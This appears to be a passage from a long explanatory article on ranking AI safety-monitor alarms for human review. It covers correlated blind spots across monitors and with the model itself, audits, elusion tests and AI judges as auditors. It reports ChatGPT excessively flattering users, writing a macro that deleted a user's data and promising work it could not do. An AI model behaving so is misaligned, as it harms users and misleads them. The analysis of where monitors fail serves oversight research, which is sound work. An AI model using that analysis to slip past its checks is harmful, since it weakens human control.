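| Ranking method | False alarms among 27 reviews |
|---|---|
| New method | 22.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a language model judging each run afresh | 18 |
| PULDA, the best earlier positive–unlabelled method | 17 |
| Non-negative risk estimator | 12.67 |
| Bekker and Davis's method | 12 |
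| Monitor's own score | 12 |

The fractions are averages over three training runs. Picking 27 alarms at random would find about 12.6 false ones, so the monitor's score did not help rank its own alarms. Bekker and Davis's method, which models the selection, also did no better than chance. With 104 reviews, the new method found 65 false alarms, compared with about 54 for the best earlier method and about 49 expected by chance.

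A difference of fewer than six alarms in 27 reviews is small, but a larger test gave a similar result. It used 4,054 further alarms from a different benchmark, with a budget to review 5% of them, or about 200. The new method found 94 false alarms, PULDA found 66 and ranking by the monitors' scores found 34. Random selection would have found about 32.

Of these alarms, 638 (16%) were false, well below the range in the first test. The share of false alarms depends on both the monitor and how many unsafe runs the benchmark contains, so neither test shows what a company would see in ordinary use.

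The top of the new queue also contained many genuine alarms. They made up 16% of the reviewed alarms in the first test and more than half in the second. Dismissing the highest-ranked alarms without reading them would therefore let unsafe runs through. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only for human review, where it could still save time when a false alarm holds up a user's work.

The method sorts only runs that the monitor has already flagged. In the worked example, it could help reviewers clear some of the 1,400 false positives sooner, but it would not reveal any of the 400 unsafe outputs outside the top 2,000. The study's known safe runs came from below the alarm threshold, but the researchers did not search there for unsafe runs the monitors missed.

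## Misses that share a cause

The 400 unsafe outputs that reviewers never reach are unlikely to be a random sample of the 1,000. A ranker learns from harms that people have already labelled, so it tends to give lower scores to harmful outputs that don't resemble them. When the ranker misses a kind of harm for this reason, the misses share a cause and can continue every day until someone searches for that kind of harm.

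If the ranker's misses were random, with a 40% chance of missing any unsafe output regardless of type, it would almost certainly catch at least one of 20 unsafe outputs from a new type of misuse. The chance of missing all 20 would be about one in 90 million. But if the ranker misses 96% of unsafe outputs of that type, the chance of missing all 20 is 44%.

Label noise, meaning wrong labels, is also different, because a second reader can often correct it. When a new kind of harm appears, every label may still follow the company's rules, because nobody has read an example of the harm or the rules have no category for it. A second reader following the same rules would agree with the first.

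### Coverage by kind of harm

Suppose 800 of the unsafe outputs in the worked example are of known kinds and 200 are of a new kind.

| | Unsafe outputs | Found | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds | 800 | 592 | 208 | 74% |
| New kind | 200 | 8 | 192 | 4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |

The new kind of harm makes up 20% of the unsafe outputs but 48% of the misses. If the company builds its test set from harms it has already labelled, it will measure 74% coverage. A larger test set of the same kinds would only make that estimate more precise.

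The performance of real monitors also varies widely by kind of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety classifiers on examples based on Instagram's rules. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 text-matching rules that block dangerous actions by AI agents. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of two collections that the developers had used to tune or extend the rules. They missed 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas that the rules did not target.

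A ranker can sometimes detect a type of harm that was absent from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment that removed four randomly chosen risk topics from a classifier's training data. On three of them, the classifier did about as well as one trained on all the topics. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. The 4% in the example therefore describes an unfavourable case, in which the harm looks much like ordinary output. But the removed topics came from the same dataset as the rest, and a harm that nobody anticipated could differ more from the training data.

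### Why a different loss doesn't help

Every ranking loss described earlier depends only on the scores and labels of the training outputs. If none of them are of the new kind, two rankers can have the same loss even though one puts the new kind at the top of the queue and the other at the bottom. Any success with the new kind comes from its resemblance to known harms.

The training data may instead contain the new kind labeled "safe", for example because the company added unread outputs with that label. Under any of these losses, fitting the labels better then tends to push the new kind further down the queue.

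### Two rankers that miss the same outputs

The company could add a second ranker with its own 2,000 reviews. Suppose each ranker misses 40% of unsafe outputs. If their misses are independent, both rankers miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of unsafe outputs, or 160 a day.

To allow for overlap, let X be 1 if the first ranker misses a randomly chosen unsafe output and 0 if it finds it, and let Y be the same for the second ranker. Their averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product XY is 1 only when both rankers miss, so its average is the share missed by both. The covariance of X and Y is that share minus p₁p₂. Their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

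missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two rankers each miss 40% of unsafe outputs and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss the same output is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. Out of 1,000 unsafe outputs, both rankers miss 280. The second finds only 120 of the 400 that the first missed, instead of the 240 it would find if the misses were independent.

A gap in coverage is enough to create such a correlation. Suppose both rankers find 74% of outputs of known kinds and 4% of outputs of the new kind, and their misses within each kind are independent. The rankers then share 238 misses, 54 of known kinds and 184 of the new kind. The formula gives a correlation of 0.33.

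A weaker ranker with different strengths could be just as useful. If the second ranker found only 30% of the known kinds but 50% of the new kind, its overall coverage would be 34%. Together, the two rankers would miss 242 outputs, almost the same as before, but only 96 of them would be of the new kind.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same formula to study pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true. They tested 15 models from five families on five datasets. In their written answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements on average. With probes that read the models' internal states, the figure fell to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers, so the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy.

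Choosing models from different families made little difference to shared errors. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly. In the worked example, the same fall in correlation would catch 24 more unsafe outputs a day, but this gain would nearly disappear if the less correlated ranker missed 45% of unsafe outputs instead of 40%.

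Larger panels don't necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges gives

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

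All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The same measure came to 5.8 for human annotators. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, but the models still tended to disagree with the majority on the same items.

Models' errors overlap even more when they predict future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, so replacing two monitors with better ones may make their remaining mistakes overlap more.

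With three or more monitors, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Three monitors might each miss half of the unsafe outputs, with each pair missing a quarter together, as independence predicts. If every unsafe output is missed by either none or exactly two of them, all three never fail together. If every unsafe output is instead missed by either exactly one or all three, they all fail on a quarter of the outputs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

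Yang's tests are closer to safety monitoring. They covered 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. An action counted as caught if a monitor blocked it or referred it to a person.

| Pair of monitors | Miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text-matching rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

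The two language models' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. Some of this correlation may come from actions that are hard to judge. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Using models from different companies gave no clear advantage. The rules added more because they work differently, although the data are too limited to prove that their misses are independent of the models'.

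Combining different methods helps only if they also work on the harm in question. Rules that miss 52.9% of dangerous actions in an unfamiliar area will let through about half of what a language model misses there, even if the two methods' misses are independent. Greater accuracy does not always help either. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule system's misses by about a fifth or more, but caught no action that any combination of three language models had missed.

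### Monitors that share the model's own errors

Monitors can also make the same mistakes as the AI system they watch. When a model refuses a harmful request, its output is usually safe, so a monitor is most useful for harmful requests the model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary prompts and tested them on 647 harmful requests. For every monitor, the share of requests caught was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large among those the model refused as among those it answered.

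Karne then looked at 344 requests that the model answered in some versions but refused in others. The best monitor missed 153 and the worst missed 321. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, the two missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. When a pair shared the 1% limit on false positives, flagging every request that either one flagged never beat the best single monitor.

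The shared limit explains much of that result. Each monitor in a pair had to use a stricter threshold, so it missed more requests than it would have alone. The best pair missed 163 requests. Even if the two monitors' misses had been independent, the pair would have missed 149, only four fewer than the best single monitor. Two rankers that share 2,000 reviews have the same problem, but the earlier calculation assumed 2,000 reviews for each ranker.

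In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (October 2026) treated a model's refusal as a way of detecting harm. They studied 15 language models and 38 monitors that read the models' internal states. The main test had 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, all rewritten from existing requests. A typical model refused about 24 of the harmless prompts. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

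The table gives medians across the 15 models. Latent Guard is an earlier method that compares a prompt's internal representation with the average representations of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, reading at the end of the request | 23% |
| Simple classifier based on word counts | 24% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier | 40% |
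| Latent Guard, reading just before the reply | 44% |

Just before the reply, the internal state already reflects whether the model is about to refuse. To test whether Latent Guard was detecting that decision, Mishra and colleagues compared scores on prompts that one model refused and another answered. Scores taken just before the reply tended to match whether each model refused, while scores taken at the end of the request mostly did not. Among the 38 monitors, every one that clearly caught more than refusal did also tracked the model's decision. Such a monitor can catch requests that the model nearly refuses, but it is a poor check on requests that the model shows no sign of refusing.

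The comparison probably understates how well refusal works. The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, and in an audit of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Even so, refusal and the guards missed many of the same requests in one group of 750 harmful ones. For the three models examined in detail, between 366 and 568 of these requests counted as answered and also got past Llama Guard 3 and both versions of Latent Guard.

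These studies mostly tested monitors on what they read before a model replied. A ranker that reads the finished output has more evidence and might do better. But none of the tests involved people who adapted their behaviour to evade a particular monitor. Such evasion could make joint misses more common.

### A harm that investigators weren't looking for

A serious problem can fall outside a company's searches, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began getting emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood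 them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. After releasing a new model in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another estimate was that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures indicate how many conversations a search for distress might have found, but not how often the chatbot caused the problem. OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

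In 2020, OpenAI employees debated the risks to emotionally vulnerable people who used a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company can therefore know about a risk for years and still lack the labels or searches that would bring examples of it to reviewers.

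Adding "psychological distress" to a list of harms may not be enough. In the simulated conversations in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of harmful replies came in the early stages of a crisis, when people expressed distress indirectly. A ranker trained on explicit statements about suicide could miss many of those conversations.

### Finding new kinds of harm

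One way to search without labelled examples is to rank outputs by an anomaly score, which measures how unusual each one is. Gorbett and colleagues define such a score as the distance of two models' combined internal states from the average. But most high-scoring outputs are harmless. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of outputs in the worked example included half of the unsafe outputs of the new kind. Reviewers would find 100 of them among 10,000 outputs, which is 50 times the rate in ordinary traffic but still only one in 100.

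A harmful pattern may also be too common to look unusual. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it within days and restored a March version that Sam Altman also considered too flattering. When the default model flatters users throughout the service, a flattering conversation may look normal next to others from the same day. Comparing it with older conversations would be more likely to show the change.

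OpenAI has also tried a more open-ended search, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). AI judges look for past conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Other models group the findings into common themes. The judges found a case in which ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data, and another in which it kept promising work it could not do. More capable judges were better at finding real problems and rating how serious they were.

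Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This narrows the search only modestly. If 5% of conversations showed worsening mood and had twice the violation rate of the rest, they would contain about 10% of all violations. The system can also flag a problematic conversation for the wrong reason. It flagged one possible scam, in which a user asked for help with messages begging someone for a gift card, because the messages expressed distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

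Mood is a poor guide when people enjoy a harmful conversation. Users in OpenAI's tests preferred the flattering April version and were more likely to return to it daily. Someone who becomes convinced they have made a great discovery may seem happier as the conversation continues. AI judges could also look for other signs, but if they resemble the model they are checking, they may share its errors.

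User reports don't depend on the ranker or its labels, and they gave OpenAI an early warning in 2025. But many of the people who wrote in March described conversations they found wonderful, so someone at the company still had to recognise a possible harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations that people had submitted and developed a list of message types associated with psychological harm. It suggests that giving people words for such experiences can help more of them come forward. Reports can't show how common a harm is, because many affected people never write.

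A company can label the examples it finds and use them to retrain its monitors. When Karne fine-tuned one monitor on new harmful and harmless examples, its coverage of requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%, again with a limit of 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. But false positives on harmless prompts containing alarming words rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. In a version with less varied training data, adding 1,350 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones cut coverage from 42% to 4%, because the monitor learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety.

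## Measuring what the queue leaves out

Reviewers' verdicts are enough to calculate precision but not coverage, which also depends on the outputs they didn't read. If M is the number of unsafe outputs among those, coverage is

600 / (600 + M)

In the worked example M is 400, but the reviewers would reach the same 2,000 verdicts if M were 40 or 4,000. Coverage would then be 94% or 13% instead of 60%. To estimate M, someone has to read outputs from below the cut-off.

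### How lawyers overestimated their coverage

Lawyers have long faced this problem when they search large collections of files for evidence. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports a test of an IBM search system on just under 40,000 documents from a corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned the requests into keyword searches. The lawyers wanted to find at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

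On average across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, 79% of the documents found were relevant, but the searches found only about 20% of all the relevant documents. For most requests, under 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. The researchers instead sampled the parts where they expected to find missed documents. The 20% is therefore an upper limit, since any relevant documents elsewhere would reduce it.

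The lawyers knew the case well, but they saw only the documents the searches returned, and most of those were relevant. The searches missed documents that used unexpected words. Some people, especially those who might be to blame, called the accident at the centre of one request an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A modern ranker doesn't depend on exact keywords, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to it. But a company that sees mostly unsafe outputs at the top of its queue could become overconfident for the same reason.

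### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers read a random sample of n of the 998,000 unread outputs. The company estimates M by multiplying the number of unsafe outputs in the sample by 998,000/n. With 2,000 extra reviews, each unsafe output found adds 499 to the estimate, and the expected number found is only 0.8.

| Unsafe outputs found | Probability | Estimate of M | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
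| 0 | 45% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 499 | 55% |
| 2 | 14% | 998 | 38% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 1,497 or more | 29% or less |

The estimate of M is right on average, but a single audit will most likely find nothing that the ranker missed.

A simple calculation shows how many unsafe outputs there could still be when an audit finds none. If a share p of the unread outputs is unsafe, the chance that n random ones are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives

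pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of n items finds no unsafe outputs, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that their true share is below 3/n. For 2,000 reviews, the limit is 0.15%, or about 1,500 unsafe outputs, so coverage could be as low as 29%.

The company would have to audit about 50,000 outputs to expect to find 20 unsafe ones, which would take all its reviewers 25 days. If they found exactly 20, the 95% confidence interval for coverage would still run from about 49% to 71%.

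*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that the sample size needed to estimate coverage is inversely proportional to prevalence. It gives an average sample size of 38,500 documents when 1% are relevant. Such a sample contains about 385 relevant documents, enough to measure coverage to within 5 percentage points. At 0.1% prevalence, the same calculation gives 385,000 outputs. Sampling only the unread outputs would reduce this to about 220,000, because the company already knows about the 600 unsafe outputs at the top of the queue.

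### Sampling by score

Most unread outputs have very low scores, and a good ranker is usually right about them. The company can therefore save reviews by sampling higher-scoring outputs more heavily. The inverse-propensity weights described earlier keep the estimate right on average:

estimated M = Σ 1/πᵢ

where the sum covers the unsafe outputs in the sample and πᵢ is the chance that output i had of being in it.

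Stratified sampling does this by dividing the queue into parts and sampling each separately. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random outputs from places 2,001 to 50,000 and another 1,000 from the 950,000 outputs below. Each unsafe output found in the upper part counts as 48 unsafe outputs, and each one found in the lower part counts as 950. The table compares this with spreading 2,000 reviews evenly over all unread outputs, which gives M a standard error of 447.

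| Unsafe in upper part | Unsafe in lower part | Standard error of M | Evenly spread reviews needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 20 | 193 | 10,700 |
| 300 | 100 | 331 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 300 | 538 | 1,400 |

If nearly all the missed outputs rank just below the cut-off, stratified sampling is as useful as a random audit with more than five times as many reviews. It is worse than a random audit if most of them rank near the bottom.

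The company might not notice that it was in the last situation. In 73% of such audits, reviewers would find nothing unsafe in the lower part. The estimate of M would then be about 100 on average, and the company would believe its coverage was about 86%. The other audits would give estimates far above 400, which is why the method is still right on average. Even when reviewers find nothing in the lower part, the rule of three allows for up to 2,850 unsafe outputs there.

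Importance-weighted sampling gives every item its own chance of selection instead of using a few broad groups. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, for over a year. It chooses posts with probability p proportional to

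views × (risk score + ε)

where the small constant ε ensures that even posts with very low scores have some chance of selection. The system then estimates the share of views that went to posts breaking a rule:

Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p)

The label is 1 if a post breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The risk score affects which posts the system samples but doesn't count as evidence that a post breaks the rule.

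In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn using the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. The gain in accuracy is smaller than the gain in violations found, because high-scoring violations count for less in the estimate. In a simulation, the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%, and the confidence interval became 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to produce an interval that narrow.

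Weighting the score too heavily made the estimate less precise. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring posts carried very large weights. In the main simulation, violating posts had an average score of 0.8 and other posts 0.2, so the simulation doesn't represent a ranker whose misses cluster among the lowest scores.

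*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) presents a method that adjusts each item's chance of being sampled as labels arrive. If reviewers unexpectedly found an unsafe output in a low-scoring group, such a method could direct more reviews there. But they would have to find one first, and if the lower part of the queue held 100 unsafe outputs, 1,000 reviews there would find none 90% of the time.

### Elusion tests and reviewers' mistakes

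Lawyers call a random audit of unread documents an elusion test. Elusion is the share of those documents that are relevant, which here means the share of unread outputs that are unsafe. In the worked example it is 400 out of 998,000, or 0.04%, even though the ranker misses 40% of the unsafe outputs. A low elusion rate therefore does not prove high coverage when unsafe outputs are rare.

*There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, says that elusion tests are supplementing or replacing other checks, partly because sampling a whole collection is burdensome when few documents are relevant. But an elusion test can't detect relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates with an invented example.

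| Documents that reviewers | Number | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| did not read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last sample and treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, which gives coverage of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. The example assumes very poor reviewing, and its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who generally benefit from stricter checks.

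Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a real comparison that found a similar problem, from a June 2026 working paper by the law firm Redgrave. Twenty-four people reviewed a collection of 45,004 documents with the help of a ranker. An elusion test found no relevant documents among the unread ones, so the software reported 100% coverage. An expert then read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection without knowing the earlier verdicts, and the estimated coverage was 64%. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points because the expert marked only 73 documents as relevant.

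The expert's labels weren't fully reliable either. After reading an AI system's explanations, he decided that ten documents he had rejected were relevant. Cameron points out that no second expert checked whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

The three sample sizes in the ACEDS example come from Gilbert's (2018) order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, which required an expert to label a single mixed set of 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. Gilbert describes coverage of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but also asks whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. According to ACEDS, in April 2025 a judge in an insulin-pricing case rejected a plan based on elusion alone and ordered the same three-part check.

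In the worked example, reviewers' mistakes would distort an elusion test less, because two-fifths of the unsafe outputs are unread. If reviewers missed 10% of the 600 unsafe outputs they read, true coverage would be 54%. An elusion test that estimated the 400 unread unsafe outputs exactly would put coverage at 540 / (540 + 400), or 57%.

### Deciding when to stop reading

In technology-assisted review, legal reviewers label documents in batches while software learns from the labels and chooses which documents to show next. The reviewers often have no fixed number of documents to review, so they need a rule for deciding when they have found enough relevant ones.

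A common approach is to read until relevant documents seem to have run out, then test a random sample of the unread ones. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the review ends. Otherwise the software trains on the new labels, and reviewers read more and test again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that repeating the test invalidates the result, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. In the worked example, a random audit of 2,000 unread outputs finds no unsafe ones 45% of the time. If the company repeated the audit daily until it found none, it would have a 95% chance of passing within five days, even if the ranker continued to miss 400 unsafe outputs a day.

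Checking a running estimate after every batch causes a similar bias. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the target is 50% coverage, and reviewers stop as soon as they have found half of a random sample of relevant documents. With ten documents in the sample and a large collection, true coverage at that point averages about 45%.

Their solution is to fix the stopping point in advance. Reviewers first label a random sample of the whole collection until it contains a chosen number of relevant documents. The main review then continues until it has found a set number of those documents. For 80% coverage with 95% confidence, the smallest usable sample has 14 relevant documents, and the review must find all of them. If the review had found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance of finding all 14 would be below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 documents the limit would be 5.5%, which is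 above the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

With larger samples, reviewers can stop before they have found every document in the sample.

| Relevant documents in sample | Number the review must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A larger sample takes more work at first but often reduces the total, because reviewers are less likely to read far beyond the 80% point. In tests on news articles, the highest total workload for one category was 14 times as large with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. If all 14 are required, one wrong label in the sample could also force reviewers to read nearly everything.

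The company in the worked example would need to read about 14,000 random outputs to find 14 unsafe ones. Under the rule, reviewers would then usually have to continue well past the 2,000th output, since the first 2,000 contain only 60% of the unsafe ones. They can't do that on a fixed budget, so the company can only measure the shortfall.

### Technology-assisted review for moderation

In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) adapted technology-assisted review to content moderation. They used 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, labeled for personal attacks, and 61,232 pairs of posts from the social network ASKfm, labeled for cyberbullying. From these they created 27 tasks, such as finding insults or sexist remarks. Between 0.04% and 13.4% of the items were positive, depending on the task.

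Each simulated review started with one positive and one negative example. A simple ranker then selected batches of 100 or 200 items to label, either the highest-scoring items or those with the least certain predictions. The researchers compared this with training on random items. They counted the labels used for training plus the further items people would have to read, from the top of the ranking down, to reach 80% coverage. The table gives averages after about 8,000 training labels in batches of 100.

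| How the ranker chose training items | Wikipedia: total reviews | ASKfm: total reviews |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47,106 | 42,385 |
| Highest scores | 25,950 | 30,709 |
| Least certain | 21,144 | 30,442 |

Choosing uncertain items cut the total by 55% on Wikipedia and 28% on ASKfm. Choosing the highest-scoring items did less well on Wikipedia, and with only about 200 training labels it did 15% worse than choosing at random. The researchers attribute this, for common violations, to the ranker selecting too many similar positives.

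These totals leave out the reviews needed to tell when coverage has reached 80%. Yang and colleagues used the complete labels to find that point, since a sample to estimate coverage would have added the same amount of reviewing to every method. The omission matters most for rare violations. In the rarest Wikipedia category, 0.18% of comments were positive, so finding even 14 positive examples would take about 7,800 random reviews, more than a third of the average total for the best method.

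### Paying for audits from a fixed budget

Suppose the company sets aside 200 of its 2,000 daily reviews for random audits of unread outputs. Reviewers will find an unsafe output in these audits about once every 12 days. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the last 200 places in the queue contain about 17 unsafe outputs each day, so reviewers would have found about 200 over the same 12 days if they had read those instead.

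The audit provides an estimate of coverage, but the estimate takes a long time to become useful. If reviewers find no unsafe outputs in 30 days, the upper limit under the rule of three is still about 500 missed outputs a day. After a year, reviewers will have audited 73,000 outputs and, if the number of misses stays about the same throughout, found about 29 unsafe ones, which would put coverage between roughly 51% and 69%.

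Small audits are also slow to detect a new problem. Suppose the number of misses triples from 400 to 1,200 a day, and the company investigates whenever auditors find at least three unsafe outputs in a week. Before the increase, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or once a year. After the increase, the chance of an investigation would still be only 24% each week, so the company would typically take about a month to notice.

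Reviewers may also overlook the few unsafe outputs in an audit. In the image searches described earlier, people missed 30% of targets when only 1% of images had one, and unsafe outputs are much rarer than that in an audit. If reviewers missed 30% of them, the company would on average estimate 280 misses a day instead of 400 and believe its coverage was about 68%. The shuffling suggested earlier would reduce this risk if it mixes the 200 audit outputs with the other 1,800.

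### AI judges as auditors

A language model can label far more outputs than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that using one to label Pinterest's samples cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95%. At that rate, labeling 50,000 unreviewed outputs with an AI judge would cost about as much as 2,500 human reviews.

But even a very low false positive rate matters when almost everything is safe. Suppose the judge flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 0.1% of safe ones. The 50,000 outputs contain about 20 unsafe ones, and the judge flags 18 of them along with 50 safe ones. Treating all 68 flags as correct would give an estimate of about 1,360 missed unsafe outputs a day and a coverage of 31%, which is about half the true coverage.

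A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works backwards from the judge's error rates. Let r be the share of unsafe outputs that the judge recognises, f the share of safe outputs that it flags, and θ the true share of unsafe outputs. The judge then flags a share rθ + f(1 − θ) of all outputs, so

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Here the judge flags 0.136% of outputs. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.04%, which is correct.

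Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating r and f from human labels on part of the same sample. They normally report the uncorrected figure, but apply the correction when f is more than about a tenth of the share flagged. In the worked example, f is almost three-quarters of that share, so a small error in f greatly changes the corrected figure. People checking 2,000 random outputs would expect to find two false flags. If they found three, they would estimate f at 0.15%, and the corrected number of missed outputs would be negative.

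Having people check the 68 outputs that the judge flagged is far more efficient. They would confirm 18 and reject 50, which removes the false positives without needing to estimate f. Dividing 18 by 0.9 gives 20 unsafe outputs in the sample, or about 400 among all those unread. This works less well if the sample favours high scores. In the stratified audit above, one confirmed output from the lower part of the queue would add about 950 to the estimate, so a single human mistake there could greatly distort it.

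Estimating r is harder, because most of the unsafe outputs available for testing the judge come from the top of the queue. The judge may flag 90% of those but only 30% of the unsafe outputs that the ranker missed, especially if the two models tend to miss the same kinds of output. It would then flag six of the 20 unsafe outputs in the sample. Dividing by 0.9 would give an estimate of only 133 missed outputs a day, and coverage would appear to be 82%.

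Reading 2,000 of the outputs that the judge didn't flag would rarely reveal the mistake. People would find an average of 0.6 unsafe outputs if the judge recognised 30%, and 0.1 if it recognised 90%, so they would probably find none in either case. Unless people can read many more unflagged outputs, it is safer not to divide by r. Apart from sampling error, the confirmed finds then give a minimum for the number of misses and a maximum for coverage, much like Blair and Maron's 20%.

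## How AI outputs are ranked for human review

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it sent the ChatGPT conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team of people trained on its usage policies. The team could ban accounts and refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

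OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process as of April. Software looks for warning signs using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained staff read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They may find a violation, dismiss the case, give it a low priority or escalate it for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't specified a target, a means and a time.

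OpenAI's review process resembles a threshold followed by human triage more than a queue sorted by score. Reviewers do some ranking, since they give some cases a low priority. But in its two posts, OpenAI doesn't explain what order people read new flags in, how many they can read in a day or what share of dangerous conversations they reach.

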